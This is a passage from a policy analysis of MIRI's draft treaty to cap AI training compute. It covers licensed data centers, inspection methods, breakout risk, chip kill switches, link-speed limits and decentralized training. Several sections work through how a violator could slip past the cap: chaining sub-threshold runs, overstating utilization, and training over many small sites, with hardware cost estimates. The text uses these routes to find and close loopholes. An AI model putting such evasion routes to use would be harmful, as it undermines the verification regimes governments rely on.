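Under the draft, having a license would amount to being on the CTB's list of declared facilities and meeting a set of conditions. Owners would keep their chips. Clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents could normally stay where they are once their owners had installed tamper-proof equipment and improved physical security, while those below 1,000 would have to move into larger sites. Governments could encourage the move with subsidized electricity, or buy the chips outright.

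The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. In 12 hours, 100,000 chips could do more than four times the computation that the Strict Threshold allows, so occasional visits would be useless at a large site. The draft therefore requires continuous on-site verification, which could include resident inspectors, cameras and sensors. Other industries already have similar oversight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate unless federal inspectors are present. The IAEA operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras worldwide and has over 23,000 seals on nuclear equipment and material.

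A declared facility could run existing models, do computing unrelated to AI, and train new models above the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP if both American and Chinese inspectors approved. During a training run, the developer could change the training procedure only in small ways that the CTB had cleared beforehand, and would have to hand over intermediate versions of the model on request. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of the building.

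This procedure would work well if there were few such runs, but a large site can do many. At the speed MIRI assumes, 100,000 H100s do 10^22 FLOP in about 100 seconds. A company that set aside 1 percent of those chips for research could finish eight runs of that size every day, each needing two signatures. The CTB could shorten the queue by presuming approval for work it considers safe, such as medical models.

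Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, and the draft's definitions don't make clear whether successive runs on the same model are added together. If they aren't, the operator of a 100,000-chip site could train for 99 seconds, save the weights, declare the run finished and start another from those weights. After about 100 runs and three hours, the model would have had 10^24 FLOP of training without any approval. An inspector would recognize the trick, but the operator could argue that the text allows it. The draft should count all the computation that went into a set of weights, however many runs it took.

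An operator who broke the conditions would lose permissions in stages. The CTB could refuse a run if the developer withheld data, pause one already under way, or keep a site's chips switched off if it could not verify their use. Under that last rule, in Article VII, even an honest company could lose the use of its data center because nobody had worked out how to check it. The article offers no compensation. Scher and colleagues do cite the Fifth Amendment as a legal basis for centralizing chips, and it lets the US government take private property for public purposes only if it pays the owner.

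### Checking what the chips are doing

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which describes how rival governments could check the use of large sites without learning each other's secrets. At a known data center, inspectors have to confirm that the work the operator declares is genuine and that it accounts for everything the chips did.

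In one approach, the operator records the code, data and models used for each job, preferably in a form that keeps them confidential. Inspectors pick samples of the declared work and repeat them on a small cluster that both governments guard. If the results match, the declaration is probably true for those samples. Inspectors then add up all the declared work and compare the total with an estimate from the site's power meters and other sensors. A gap suggests that the chips also did undeclared work.

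Repeating the work is hard because AI chips do not always give exactly the same output when they run the same job twice. An operator might also write code and data that pass the partial check while hiding something else. Baker and colleagues list how to test for such fakes as an unsolved problem.

They describe six methods, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others if governments developed it fully:

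| Method | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | Governments may not trust the chips' suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
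| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare total activity with declared work and rerun samples | Needs trusted clusters and better models of how much power a job should use |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations privately | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
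| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but the technical ones are much less ready. Baker and colleagues think that governments could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, and many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested against attempts to defeat them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop security features that would hold up against a government that cheats in secret but fears getting caught. They hope that retrofitting existing chips would take another one to two years, so chips could verify their own use three to seven years after serious work began.

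### How precise the checks would have to be

Even good verification might miss violations of a cap as low as MIRI's. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips working for several months. At MIRI's assumed speed, 2,000 H100s running for two months would do about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the Strict Threshold. A system that reliably caught runs of that size could still miss many smaller ones that MIRI wants to ban.

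Measuring what chips do brings back the kind of error the IAEA faces in accounting for uranium, and that error matters most at the biggest sites. If inspectors at a 100,000-chip site could account for 99 percent of the chips' work, the remaining 1 percent would equal the output of 1,000 chips, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. To leave no more unexplained work than 16 chips could do, inspectors would have to account for 99.98 percent.

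An operator could also overstate how much computing a job needs. Utilization varies widely between training runs, so an operator might declare 30 percent utilization for a job that good engineers could have run at 50 percent. At 50 percent, the job would need only 60,000 of the site's 100,000 chips, and the other 40,000 could exceed the Strict Threshold in seven hours. To catch this, inspectors need to know the best utilization a job could achieve and how much power it would draw. Baker and colleagues also consider this an open problem.

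These figures assume that the cheater can hide the work from everyone at the site, which would be hard with inspectors in the building and engineers who might report it. Methods that rely on people therefore seem more important than their simplicity suggests, at least for the first few years.

An easier check would be for inspectors to allow only slow cables between chips at sites licensed to run existing models. With the algorithms of 2025, training a model needs much faster links than running one, so slow cables would make large training runs impractical without anyone having to inspect code. However, they would hinder reinforcement learning less than pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well, and making the attempts is much the same work as answering customers.

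Running existing models is hard to supervise. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to tell whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work, such as research on superintelligence. They did not consider the problem urgent in August 2025, but AI agents have since contributed to the NanoGPT speedrun, the kind of research the agreement would restrict. AI companies already monitor customers for attempts to make biological weapons, and a license could require similar monitoring for AI research. This would mean reading much more of what ordinary users type.

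The draft also allows lighter inspection at sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence facilities, where foreign inspectors might get less physical access and rely more on automated monitoring. Governments would probably refuse to sign without this provision. But a government that wanted to cheat would choose one of those sites, because automated monitoring is the least mature form of verification. The only drawback Scher and colleagues acknowledge is that other countries might see the arrangement as unfair.

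Until the technology improves, Scher and colleagues expect that sites will have to either keep inspectors present at all times or shut down. MIRI's assurance that companies could keep running existing models therefore holds only if the CTB trusts inspectors, cameras and slow cables enough to let the sites operate. If it doesn't, a halt to new training would also shut down many of the AI services people already use, and the economic objection to the agreement would become much stronger.

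### The AI Diffusion Rule

The nearest legal model for such a license is a US export rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to send advanced AI chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to anyone in any country. Officials would review each application based on the sensitivity of the destination, the amount of computing power involved and the recipient's security commitments. The rule aimed to ensure that companies built the large clusters needed for training in countries with a low risk of diversion.

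A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. Companies could also apply for authorization to build large data centers abroad without getting a license for each shipment. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, one kind of authorization was open only to companies headquartered in a list of approved countries. Another, which covered a single country at a time, was open to companies from anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. Chips that a company without authorization bought under license counted against a quota for the country where it put them, while an authorized company had its own quota.

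The owner of the chips had to apply, but if other companies owned the building, guarded it or controlled access to the machines, the applicant might have to name them and get written assurances from them. A chip authority could copy this rule, since the company that owns the chips in a data center often does not run the building. The security conditions were meant to prevent the theft of chips and model weights. They included the US government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud services, along with checks on ownership, suppliers and staff. An inspector could not tell from any of these conditions whether the owner was using the chips for a prohibited training run.

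The exemption would also be far too large for MIRI's purposes. A buyer with 1,700 H100s could reach the Strict Threshold in a week and, because the allowance renewed every year, could have 5,100 after three years.

Critics objected to the rule from the start. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* reports complaints that the restrictions were too broad and would weaken American firms, letting foreign competitors fill the gap and catch up with American technology. The Trump administration agreed, and in May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. According to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would stifle American innovation.

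The rule stayed on the books for another 18 months. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO, Congress's auditor, whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury reports that GAO decided the instruction not to enforce was a rule, and that BIS had not submitted it. In November 2026, BIS's rule on remote access rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that it kept the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made chips. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) reports that the official notice describes the Diffusion Rule as never enforced.

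The Diffusion Rule is weak evidence about whether licensing large data centers works, because nobody ever had to comply with it. It is better evidence of how easily a government can abandon such a system, since a single agency dropped it by press release four months after publishing it. Under MIRI's agreement, one government could not loosen the chip limit alone, but the inspections would still depend on national agencies that a new administration could tell to stop.

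The industry's fear of foreign competitors applies much less to MIRI's plan, because the agreement would bind both the United States and China. The Diffusion Rule would have restricted American exporters while leaving Chinese companies free to sell. Complexity is a more serious objection. A license under MIRI's agreement would need quotas, security rules and ownership checks like those in the Diffusion Rule, plus resident inspectors and a way to verify what every chip is doing.

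Export licensing also has a weaker penalty than a chip authority would need. Data centers that miss the 90-day deadline in the November 2026 rule "face future export restrictions". That threat matters to a company that needs new chips every few years, but it would not deter someone who already has 100,000 chips and needs them for only three hours.

### Breakout from a licensed site

Even perfect monitoring can't stop a government from openly breaking the agreement and trying to build a prohibited system before anyone else can intervene. This is called breakout, and it would happen fastest in licensed data centers.

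In MIRI's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues favor having few sites because they would need fewer inspectors and be easier to disable. They expect the threat of losing the chips to discourage a breakout. They don't require sites to be far from cities because they think data centers could be shut down without much harm to people nearby, but they note that another agreement might treat the sites as military facilities.

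But once a government has consolidated its chips, much of the preparation for a breakout is already done. A government with scattered chips would need time to collect and connect them, and other countries might notice. A government that took over a single site with 500,000 H100-equivalents could match the training computation of Grok 4 in 12 days and reach ten times that amount in four months.

Suppose a dangerous AI would take ten times the computation of Grok 4, and negotiators wanted a year of warning, as in the Iran deal. Each country could then have no more than about 160,000 H100-equivalents in total. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 14 million and China about two million. Neither country could easily use all its chips for one training run, because they are spread across many sites, but a small fraction would be enough to train such an AI within a year.

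The draft doesn't limit how many chips a country can keep in declared facilities. The Executive Council may limit the yearly production of new chips, so that countries can replace old ones and expand a little without building up a stockpile. That would keep the risk of breakout from growing, but with current stocks breakout would already take only days or weeks. The 16-chip limit applies only to people who would need years to exceed the training cap.

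Another problem is that the United States, with seven times as many chips as China, could break out much faster. The Chinese government would therefore have good reason to demand cuts before it signed. To reach equal numbers, American companies would have to give up most of their data centers.

A fast breakout also leaves little time for a response. If the United States or China were the violator, the Executive Council could do nothing, because it acts only by consensus. The other government would have to act alone, within days, against a nuclear power.

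### Kill switches and shared control

Scher and colleagues describe three ways to make leaving the agreement harder, but include none of them in their draft. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's clusters, letting either government permanently shut down the other's chips. Manufacturers could build locks into new chips so that the chips run only while several governments keep renewing their approval. Or countries could put important AI infrastructure in third countries, where others could seize or destroy it if the owner withdrew.

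Kill switches would be the quickest remedy, but they would let one government wreck the other's AI industry over a false alarm, and a hacker who stole the controls could do the same. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with any verification device that can also punish, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. With only two parties, that safeguard would fail, because the violator would have to approve its own shutdown. Adding a third government and letting any two of the three act would work better, if the United States and China could find one they both trusted.

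If chips have locks that need regular renewal, a government can respond to a violation by not renewing them. However, the violator's chips would keep working until the last approval ran out, so approvals would have to expire within a few days to stop a breakout that takes a week. Chips without locks would also remain in use for years.

Moving data centers abroad would require no new chip technology, but it seems impractical because so many would have to move. To get the year of warning described above, the United States could keep at most about 1 percent of its chips at home. The other 14 million or so would need more than 20 gigawatts of power in countries that neither the United States nor China could easily overrun.

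Other plans would have governments develop advanced AI together so that none of them needed to race. A jointly staffed facility would make secret violations harder, because engineers from each country would work side by side and see the same code. Scher and colleagues oppose building superintelligence this way now, since an international body would know no better than a company how to make it safe. But they list a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for eventually lifting the halt, and their staged plan would have countries pool resources so that fewer needed their own AI programs.

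The country hosting a joint facility could expel the foreign staff and keep the chips. If the facility were the only one allowed to train advanced models, whoever seized it would have no competitor with comparable hardware. Two smaller facilities, one in each country and both with mixed staff, would be safer, because a government that seized its own site would lose access to the other's.

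## Limiting by technical means how many chips can work together

Because owners can change the cables after an inspection, several proposals would make it physically difficult for more than a set number of chips to train one model together. Chip makers could build the limit into new chips, or operators could divide existing chips into small groups (pods) connected only by slow links.

### Building the limit into the chip

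The idea of a "fixed set" of chips comes from 2024 work at RAND, an American research institute. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a manufacturer would assemble chips into a pod with fast links inside it and only very slow links to the outside. The chips would check for unauthorized changes, such as altered software or an extra chip, and stop working if they found any.

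O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap. Each chip has a cryptographic identity, which other chips check before exchanging data with it. A chip accepts only a limited number of partners, and only a regulator can authorize more. Chips could enforce this by encrypting everything they send, so that only partners with the key can read it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests letting pairs of chips communicate only with explicit permission, which could require signatures from several parties. If both American and Chinese officials had to sign, neither government could enlarge a cluster alone.

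Limiting chips to working within a fixed set is harder to loosen than an adjustable cap, but it makes broken chips difficult to replace, and chips in large clusters often break. O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question whether there is a secure way to admit a replacement. An adjustable cap solves this problem, but anyone who learned to forge the regulator's authorization could raise the cap.

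Fixed sets of 16 H100-equivalents would suit MIRI's limit well. Ten owners with 16 chips each could no longer form one fast cluster by moving their chips into the same room. Sellers could also export chips in fixed sets, which rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists as a way to enforce conditions on foreign buyers. However, fixed sets would not restrict the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents already sold.

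### Why slow links stop training but not use

For existing chips, the limit has to go into the network around them. In the most common way of training across many pods, each pod holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. After every step, the pods average their updates, each about as large as the model. A pod that answers written questions only has to receive and send text.

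Scher and Thiergart calculated the difference for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta trained on pods of 128 H100s. At two bytes per weight, an update is about 810 gigabytes. A training step took 6.2 seconds, so to keep up, each pod would have to send and receive:

810 GB ÷ 6.2 seconds = 131 GB/s

To estimate the traffic when people use the model, they started from a test in which 16 chips read about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. A pod of 128 chips would read 40,000. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each one:

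40,000 tokens per second × 17 bits = 85 KB/s

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much communication. Scher and Thiergart assume that a violator could shrink the updates 100-fold and exchange them 100 times less often, as some published methods already do on a smaller scale. Each pod would then need only 13.1 MB/s. They suggest a limit of 125 KB/s (1 megabit per second) in each direction, which is enough for text but about 100 times too slow even for this reduced communication. Sending one compressed update would take 18 hours, while the training schedule allows about 10 minutes.

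A violator could instead split the model's layers among the pods and pass intermediate results from one pod to the next. This needs much less communication than exchanging updates. But in Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 pods could train on only about 12 tokens per second this way, or 1,250 if the violator compressed the data 100-fold. Meta's training run processed about 2.6 million tokens per second.

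Under this limit, an operator would need 75 days to load Llama 3.1 into a pod. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a switch that occasionally allows full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. Loading the model would take about 16 seconds at 400 gigabits per second. In that time the pod could receive 37 times as much data as the slow link carries in two days, so the authority would need to check that the file was an approved model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a forum post on verifying how data centers use their chips, suggests keeping a list of approved models that don't count toward the limit.

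Inspectors could check the switch's position by camera and make random visits. They would also have to look for hidden connections. Scher and Thiergart note that a link of about 500 megabits per second, roughly the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for a pod to join a training run. They therefore suggest enclosing each pod in a shield that blocks radio signals.

### How slow the links have to be

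Published limits on traffic out of a pod differ by a factor of 10,000. The highest, which would hold chips below 1 GB/s outside an authorized pod, appears in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 mechanisms for controlling AI through hardware. Ansari traces it to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which raised it as an idea in a request for comment. A recent design, Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, caps each rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips at 125 MB/s. The table shows how long a pod would take to send one of the compressed 8.1-gigabyte updates in Scher and Thiergart's example.

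| Proposal | Pod | Limit in each direction | Time to send one compressed update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for comment reported by Ansari | Authorized set of chips | 1 GB/s | 8 seconds |
| Lucid Computing | 72 Blackwell chips | 125 MB/s | 65 seconds |
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s | 125 KB/s | 18 hours |
| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* | Server rack of about 100 H100-equivalents | 100 KB/s | 23 hours |

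The first limit looks far too loose. The table applies it to the whole pod. If it applied to each chip instead, a pod of 128 chips could send 128 GB/s, almost exactly what ordinary training of Llama 3.1 requires without compression.

This probably explains much of the disagreement over whether fixed sets would work. Rahman writes that such sets would directly block the communication that distributed training needs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expects only modest benefits, which could shrink quickly as training methods improve. The paper's view seems right at 1 GB/s, but Rahman has a much stronger case at 125 KB/s, at least with current methods.

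A limit as low as 125 KB/s may be too tight for lawful use. Lucid Computing estimates that one modern rack running at full speed reads 450,000 tokens per second, or about 1.8 MB/s of raw text, which is 14 times the limit. The forum post estimates only about 20 KB/s per rack by dividing Google's reported traffic of 480 trillion tokens a month among the company's roughly 3 million H100-equivalents. But that average probably includes chips that were training models or idle, and a limit has to allow for the busiest racks.

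Lucid Computing set its cap higher because it also allows for images, which could take up to 60 MB/s. To make up for the looser cap, it gives each pod only enough memory to run today's largest models and sends every request to a random pod, so that pods can't easily pass results to one another. The company estimates that training a model ten times larger than today's would then take at least 350 times as long. The slowdown is inversely proportional to the cap, so a cap ten times higher would reduce the slowdown to 35 times. These figures come from an analysis generated with Anthropic's Claude, and nobody has yet tested them on real hardware.

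### What one pod can do alone

Slow links between pods do not stop a single pod from training a model. At the speed MIRI assumes, 128 H100s would reach the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP in 91 days and the lower post-training limit in nine days. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips, equal to about 164 H100s, would reach the Strict Threshold in 71 days. Lucid Computing acknowledges that its design gives weaker guarantees for models smaller than today's largest, and those are the models MIRI's cap would ban.

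Smaller pods would fix this, but they could not run the largest models. Lucid Computing assumes that a model the size of Claude Fable has about 6 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, storing the weights alone would take the memory of 75 H100s, which could reach the Strict Threshold in about five months. An authority that wanted people to keep using such models would have to allow pods well above the 16-chip limit.

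Pods would still be very useful at licensed sites. If each pod had to work alone, a site with 100,000 H100s would need three months to reach the Strict Threshold instead of a few hours, which would give inspectors time to notice. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends using limits on cluster size only alongside methods that track total computation, which seems right for a cap this low.

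### The US export rule on link speed

The United States has already tried controlling AI chips by the speed of the links between them. The main test in its October 2022 restrictions on exports to China covered only chips that met a threshold for arithmetic speed and could also exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips. In a briefing that month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) said that the United States now wanted as large a lead as possible in advanced chips.

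Nvidia's A100 was exactly at the 600 GB/s limit. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 reduced to 400 GB/s, and later the H800, a version of the H100 reduced from 900 GB/s to 400. Their advertised arithmetic speed for AI work was essentially unchanged. According to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the bureau found that the weaker chips China could still buy had "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which MIRI used as a reference point for the Strict Threshold, on 2,048 H800s.

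In October 2023, the bureau dropped the test. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2023) explains that the new rule instead restricted any chip that exceeded a limit on either total processing performance or that score divided by the chip's area.

CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* gives several reasons why the first version failed. Buyers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Manufacturers could understate the speed of the links, or sell chips with "configurable" speeds that a buyer could adjust after the sale. CSIS concludes that the bureau relied too heavily on link speed.

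Because the replacement ignored memory, Nvidia's H20 stayed mostly exempt even though it was very good at running models. IFP, another Washington think tank, pointed out that running models had become an important part of developing them, since developers use the output as training data and for reinforcement learning. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule on exports to China takes memory bandwidth into account. It also requires exporters to report link speed and a laboratory to test it, but it doesn't limit link speed.

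Limits on link speed may still work. The 2022 rule set its threshold at the speed of an existing product, so cutting the speed by a third was enough to avoid it, and the modified chips were still fast enough for large training runs. The proposed limits on traffic between pods are hundreds to millions of times lower than the H800's link speed.

The history is a better argument against relying on one number. If a rule limited only the speed of links between pods, an operator could build bigger pods or fill them with more memory, so the rule should limit link speed, pod size and memory. The "configurable" chips are also a warning about the adjustable cap, because if a regulator can raise a chip's limit remotely, someone can change its speed after the sale.

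### What exists and what is still a design

Ansari considers limits built into chips speculative, the lowest of four readiness levels, and limits on the surrounding equipment near-term. Nvidia's chips already exchange data much faster within a pod than outside it, but no chip shipped so far has a low limit on outside traffic designed for regulatory purposes. The H100 can encrypt its traffic with the server's main processor, and O'Gara and colleagues expected the direct links between chips to need similar hardware.

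Similar controls are common in other products. CNAS (2024) cites iPhones, which block unauthorized apps, and Google's data centers, where the company can check remotely that nobody has compromised its chips. Those systems protect the owner, or a company that wants the owner's business. A chip limit would have to hold against an owner who has physical access to the chip and possibly a government's resources.

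Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and another four years for enough chips to have them. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic, estimating two to five years to produce new chips with stronger security and replace most of the old ones. The difference depends partly on how fast companies buy chips. At recent growth rates, new chips would outnumber old ones within about a year, but a halt that restricted chip production would keep the old ones in use for much longer.

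Equipment outside the chips could be ready much sooner. Scher and Thiergart think pods with slow links are feasible in less than two years. The forum post estimates that, with about a year's preparation, governments could securely replace the fast cables between racks or install devices that cap traffic. Lucid Computing's design uses standard networking equipment, but the company has not finished a working version. It plans to let others try to defeat the system.

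Limits on network speed are quick to install but also quick to remove. Scher and Thiergart point out that a government leaving the agreement could switch its network back to full speed, so slow links would do little against breakout. Limits built into the chips would be harder to remove, though they wouldn't survive years of open effort to defeat them. Both approaches could also fail undetected if someone tampered with the equipment or if training came to need much less communication. The forum post argues that slow links alone might hardly slow reinforcement learning.

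### What slow links would cost lawful users

Bandwidth limits would affect text services least. Scher and Thiergart expect the limits to do little harm if engineers choose them well and update them, but they concede that it may be necessary to block image and video generation. At 125 KB/s, a pod of 128 H100s could send one 1-megabyte image every eight seconds, far fewer than it could produce. The authority could allow some pods faster links for this work and watch them more closely.

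AI agents would need more engineering under Lucid Computing's design, which only lets a pod receive requests and return answers. When a model needs to search the web or run a program, software outside the pod has to do it and send the result back as a new request. Because the router picks a random pod for each request, the new pod has to read the entire conversation again. Lucid Computing thinks that developers could adapt with modest changes, but that the design would be much more disruptive for anyone who fine-tunes models, debugs code interactively or runs research software on the chips.

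Scientific computing is the hardest case because climate and physics simulations can also run across many chips that exchange data constantly, so slow links would slow them too. Ansari found no analysis of what limit would stop large training runs without hindering other heavy computing, and there may be no such limit. Laboratories that do this work would probably need to keep their fast links and accept inspectors who check each job.

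## Training spread over many small sites

Slow links between pods help only at sites that inspectors can enter. The owner of a hundred groups of chips, each within MIRI's limit, could try to train one model on all of them over the internet. MIRI's draft forbids this, but inspecting any single site would not reveal it.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that policy discussions often confuse. In one, a developer trains a model across several clusters. In the other, members of a community each contribute some computing power. Most public experiments with small sites use the second arrangement. Someone breaking a treaty would more likely choose the first, because any volunteer could report the violation.

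### How sites cope with slow connections

Home internet connections are far too slow for sites to exchange full updates after every training step, as pods normally do. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review of more than 100 papers, uses DeepSeek-V3 as an example. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mbps), exchanging one update would take about eight days. The model needed some 235,000 updates, so training would take about 5,000 years.

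The main remedy is to exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, every site starts from the same weights and trains alone on its own data for a number of steps, H. It then works out how far its weights have moved and shares only that change:

site's change = shared weights − site's weights after H steps

new shared weights = old shared weights − α × average of all the sites' changes

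The factor α controls how much of the average change to apply. All the sites then restart from the new shared weights. The DiLoCo paper found that H could be as high as 500, which cuts communication 500-fold, with only a small loss in quality. Some loss is unavoidable because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Rahman compares two copies to hikers descending parallel valleys, whose average position may be on the hill between them.

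The sites can also compress what they send. In the largest public run, Covenant-72B, each site sent only the 64 biggest values out of every 4,096, rounded to two bits each, plus 12 bits to record each value's position. That is 146 times less data than the full change. Each site saved what it left out and added most of it to its next change, so small but persistent changes were eventually sent. The sites exchanged changes only every 30 steps, so they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had exchanged full changes after every step.

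More recent methods also avoid waiting for late sites. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026), every site keeps training while a coordinating program collects changes to one piece of the model at a time and merges whatever has arrived. A site that drops out can rejoin later. The method is meant to cope with broken hardware, but it would also mean that closing one illegal site might not stop the run.

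Splitting a model's layers among the sites lets machines with little memory take part, but they have to exchange data constantly. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) made this practical in *Agora* by compressing that data about 100-fold. No contributor to their system ever holds the whole model, so an inspector who seized one machine would get only part of it.

### What people have trained this way

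In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report training a model with 72.7 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Multiplying weights by tokens by six, a standard estimate of a run's computation, gives 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly half of MIRI's Strict Threshold. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a blockchain network rewarded contributors for useful work. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, with an average of 16.9 and a maximum of 20 contributing at a time.

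Covenant-72B is a respectable but dated model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.1 percent against 65.6 percent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a data center on nearly twice as many tokens. It did somewhat worse than Llama 2 on tests of common sense. The models were trained on different data, so the comparison is loose. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as the sort of model people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024, and treats the way it was trained as the remarkable part.

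| Run | Weights | Computation (FLOP) | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 approved sites with eight H100s each |
| Consilience | 40 billion | about 3 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 participants at a time, open to anyone |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | about 7 × 10^20 | 48 rented chips in five US data centers |
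| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | about 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards |

Covenant-72B still appears to be the largest run of this kind by computation, although others have used bigger models. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a test that ran for about two days and used about 1/700 as much computation as Covenant-72B before the company stopped it to save money. The test reached about 65 percent of the speed of chips in one data center. 0G, which builds blockchain-based AI infrastructure, reports that its training framework handled 107 billion weights in June 2025, but presents this as a test of the framework, not a finished model.

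The smaller runs matter more for a chip limit. The Covenant participants each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, or about 18 H100-equivalents, so MIRI's draft would have required them all to register. The INTELLECT-1 sites were each half the size of the limit, and together they did six times the computation at which MIRI would start requiring approval. Pluralis-8B also exceeded that level, in 40 days, mostly on gaming or professional graphics hardware. At the speed Avraham and colleagues report, their network would have needed about three and a half years to reach the Strict Threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten left consumer graphics cards out of their comparison of ways to control AI hardware, and didn't judge whether such cards could be used to break an agreement.

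A run can also pass from one participant to the next. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* came out of a 70-day competition in 2026 in which entrants took the current best version of a model, trained it further and replaced it if they could show a clear improvement. The best version was replaced 203 times. Entrants did not need fast links because they exchanged only finished versions. A training cap that counted each entrant's work separately might never apply, which is another reason to count all the computation used to produce a set of weights.

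Google is developing these methods for a different use, training across its own data centers. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for conventional training. In tests with up to 9 billion weights and eight groups of chips, the models scored about as well as conventionally trained ones. A government could easily find Google's data centers, but the methods are public, and large companies now have good commercial reasons to improve them.

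One published run is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems that models can be trained over ordinary internet connections. Lidin and colleagues report that exchanging changes took only 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, over connections of at most 500 Mbps down and 110 Mbps up. But by their own compression figures, each change was about 2 gigabytes. Uploading one would take almost two and a half minutes at 110 Mbps, and downloading the other 19 would take ten minutes at 500 Mbps, so the connections were probably several times faster than stated. Overlapping the exchange with training, as Google does, would hide most of the delay at the stated speeds.

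### What breaking a training cap would cost

Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate how much hardware someone would need to exceed a training cap using only sites below the 16-chip limit. Rahman assumed a 100 Mbps connection at each site, delays of 100 milliseconds between sites, and a violator who has up to 740 days while the authorities are actively searching. The simulator covers only pre-training, because later stages are easier to spread across sites.

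The estimate starts from the total computation the chips would do and reduces it for each kind of loss. Exchanging changes only occasionally loses 2 to 10 percent, and compression loses about 1 percent, a figure taken from Covenant-72B. The biggest loss usually comes from the copies drifting apart, which leaves between 15 and 90 percent of the computation, depending mainly on the number of copies and the size of the model. Splitting the model between sites causes a further loss.

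A second adjustment accounts for the fact that small sites don't have enough memory to hold large models. A violator with a lot of computing power would therefore train a model too small to use it well, and much of the extra training would be wasted. The last column of the table shows how much well-planned training in a single cluster would produce an equally good model.

| Target | Hardware cost | Share of computation that counts | Equivalent training in one cluster (FLOP) |
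|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's ban) | $1.6 million | 80 percent | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10^24) | $6.3 million | 60 percent | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | $31 million | 37 percent | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) | $91 million | 26 percent | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25) | $441 million | 15 percent | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP (California's SB 53) | $3.8 billion | 39 percent | 2.1 × 10^25 |

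The costs cover chips, servers and networking equipment, but not electricity, premises or staff. The share rises again in the last row because the simulated violator switches to splitting the model between sites.

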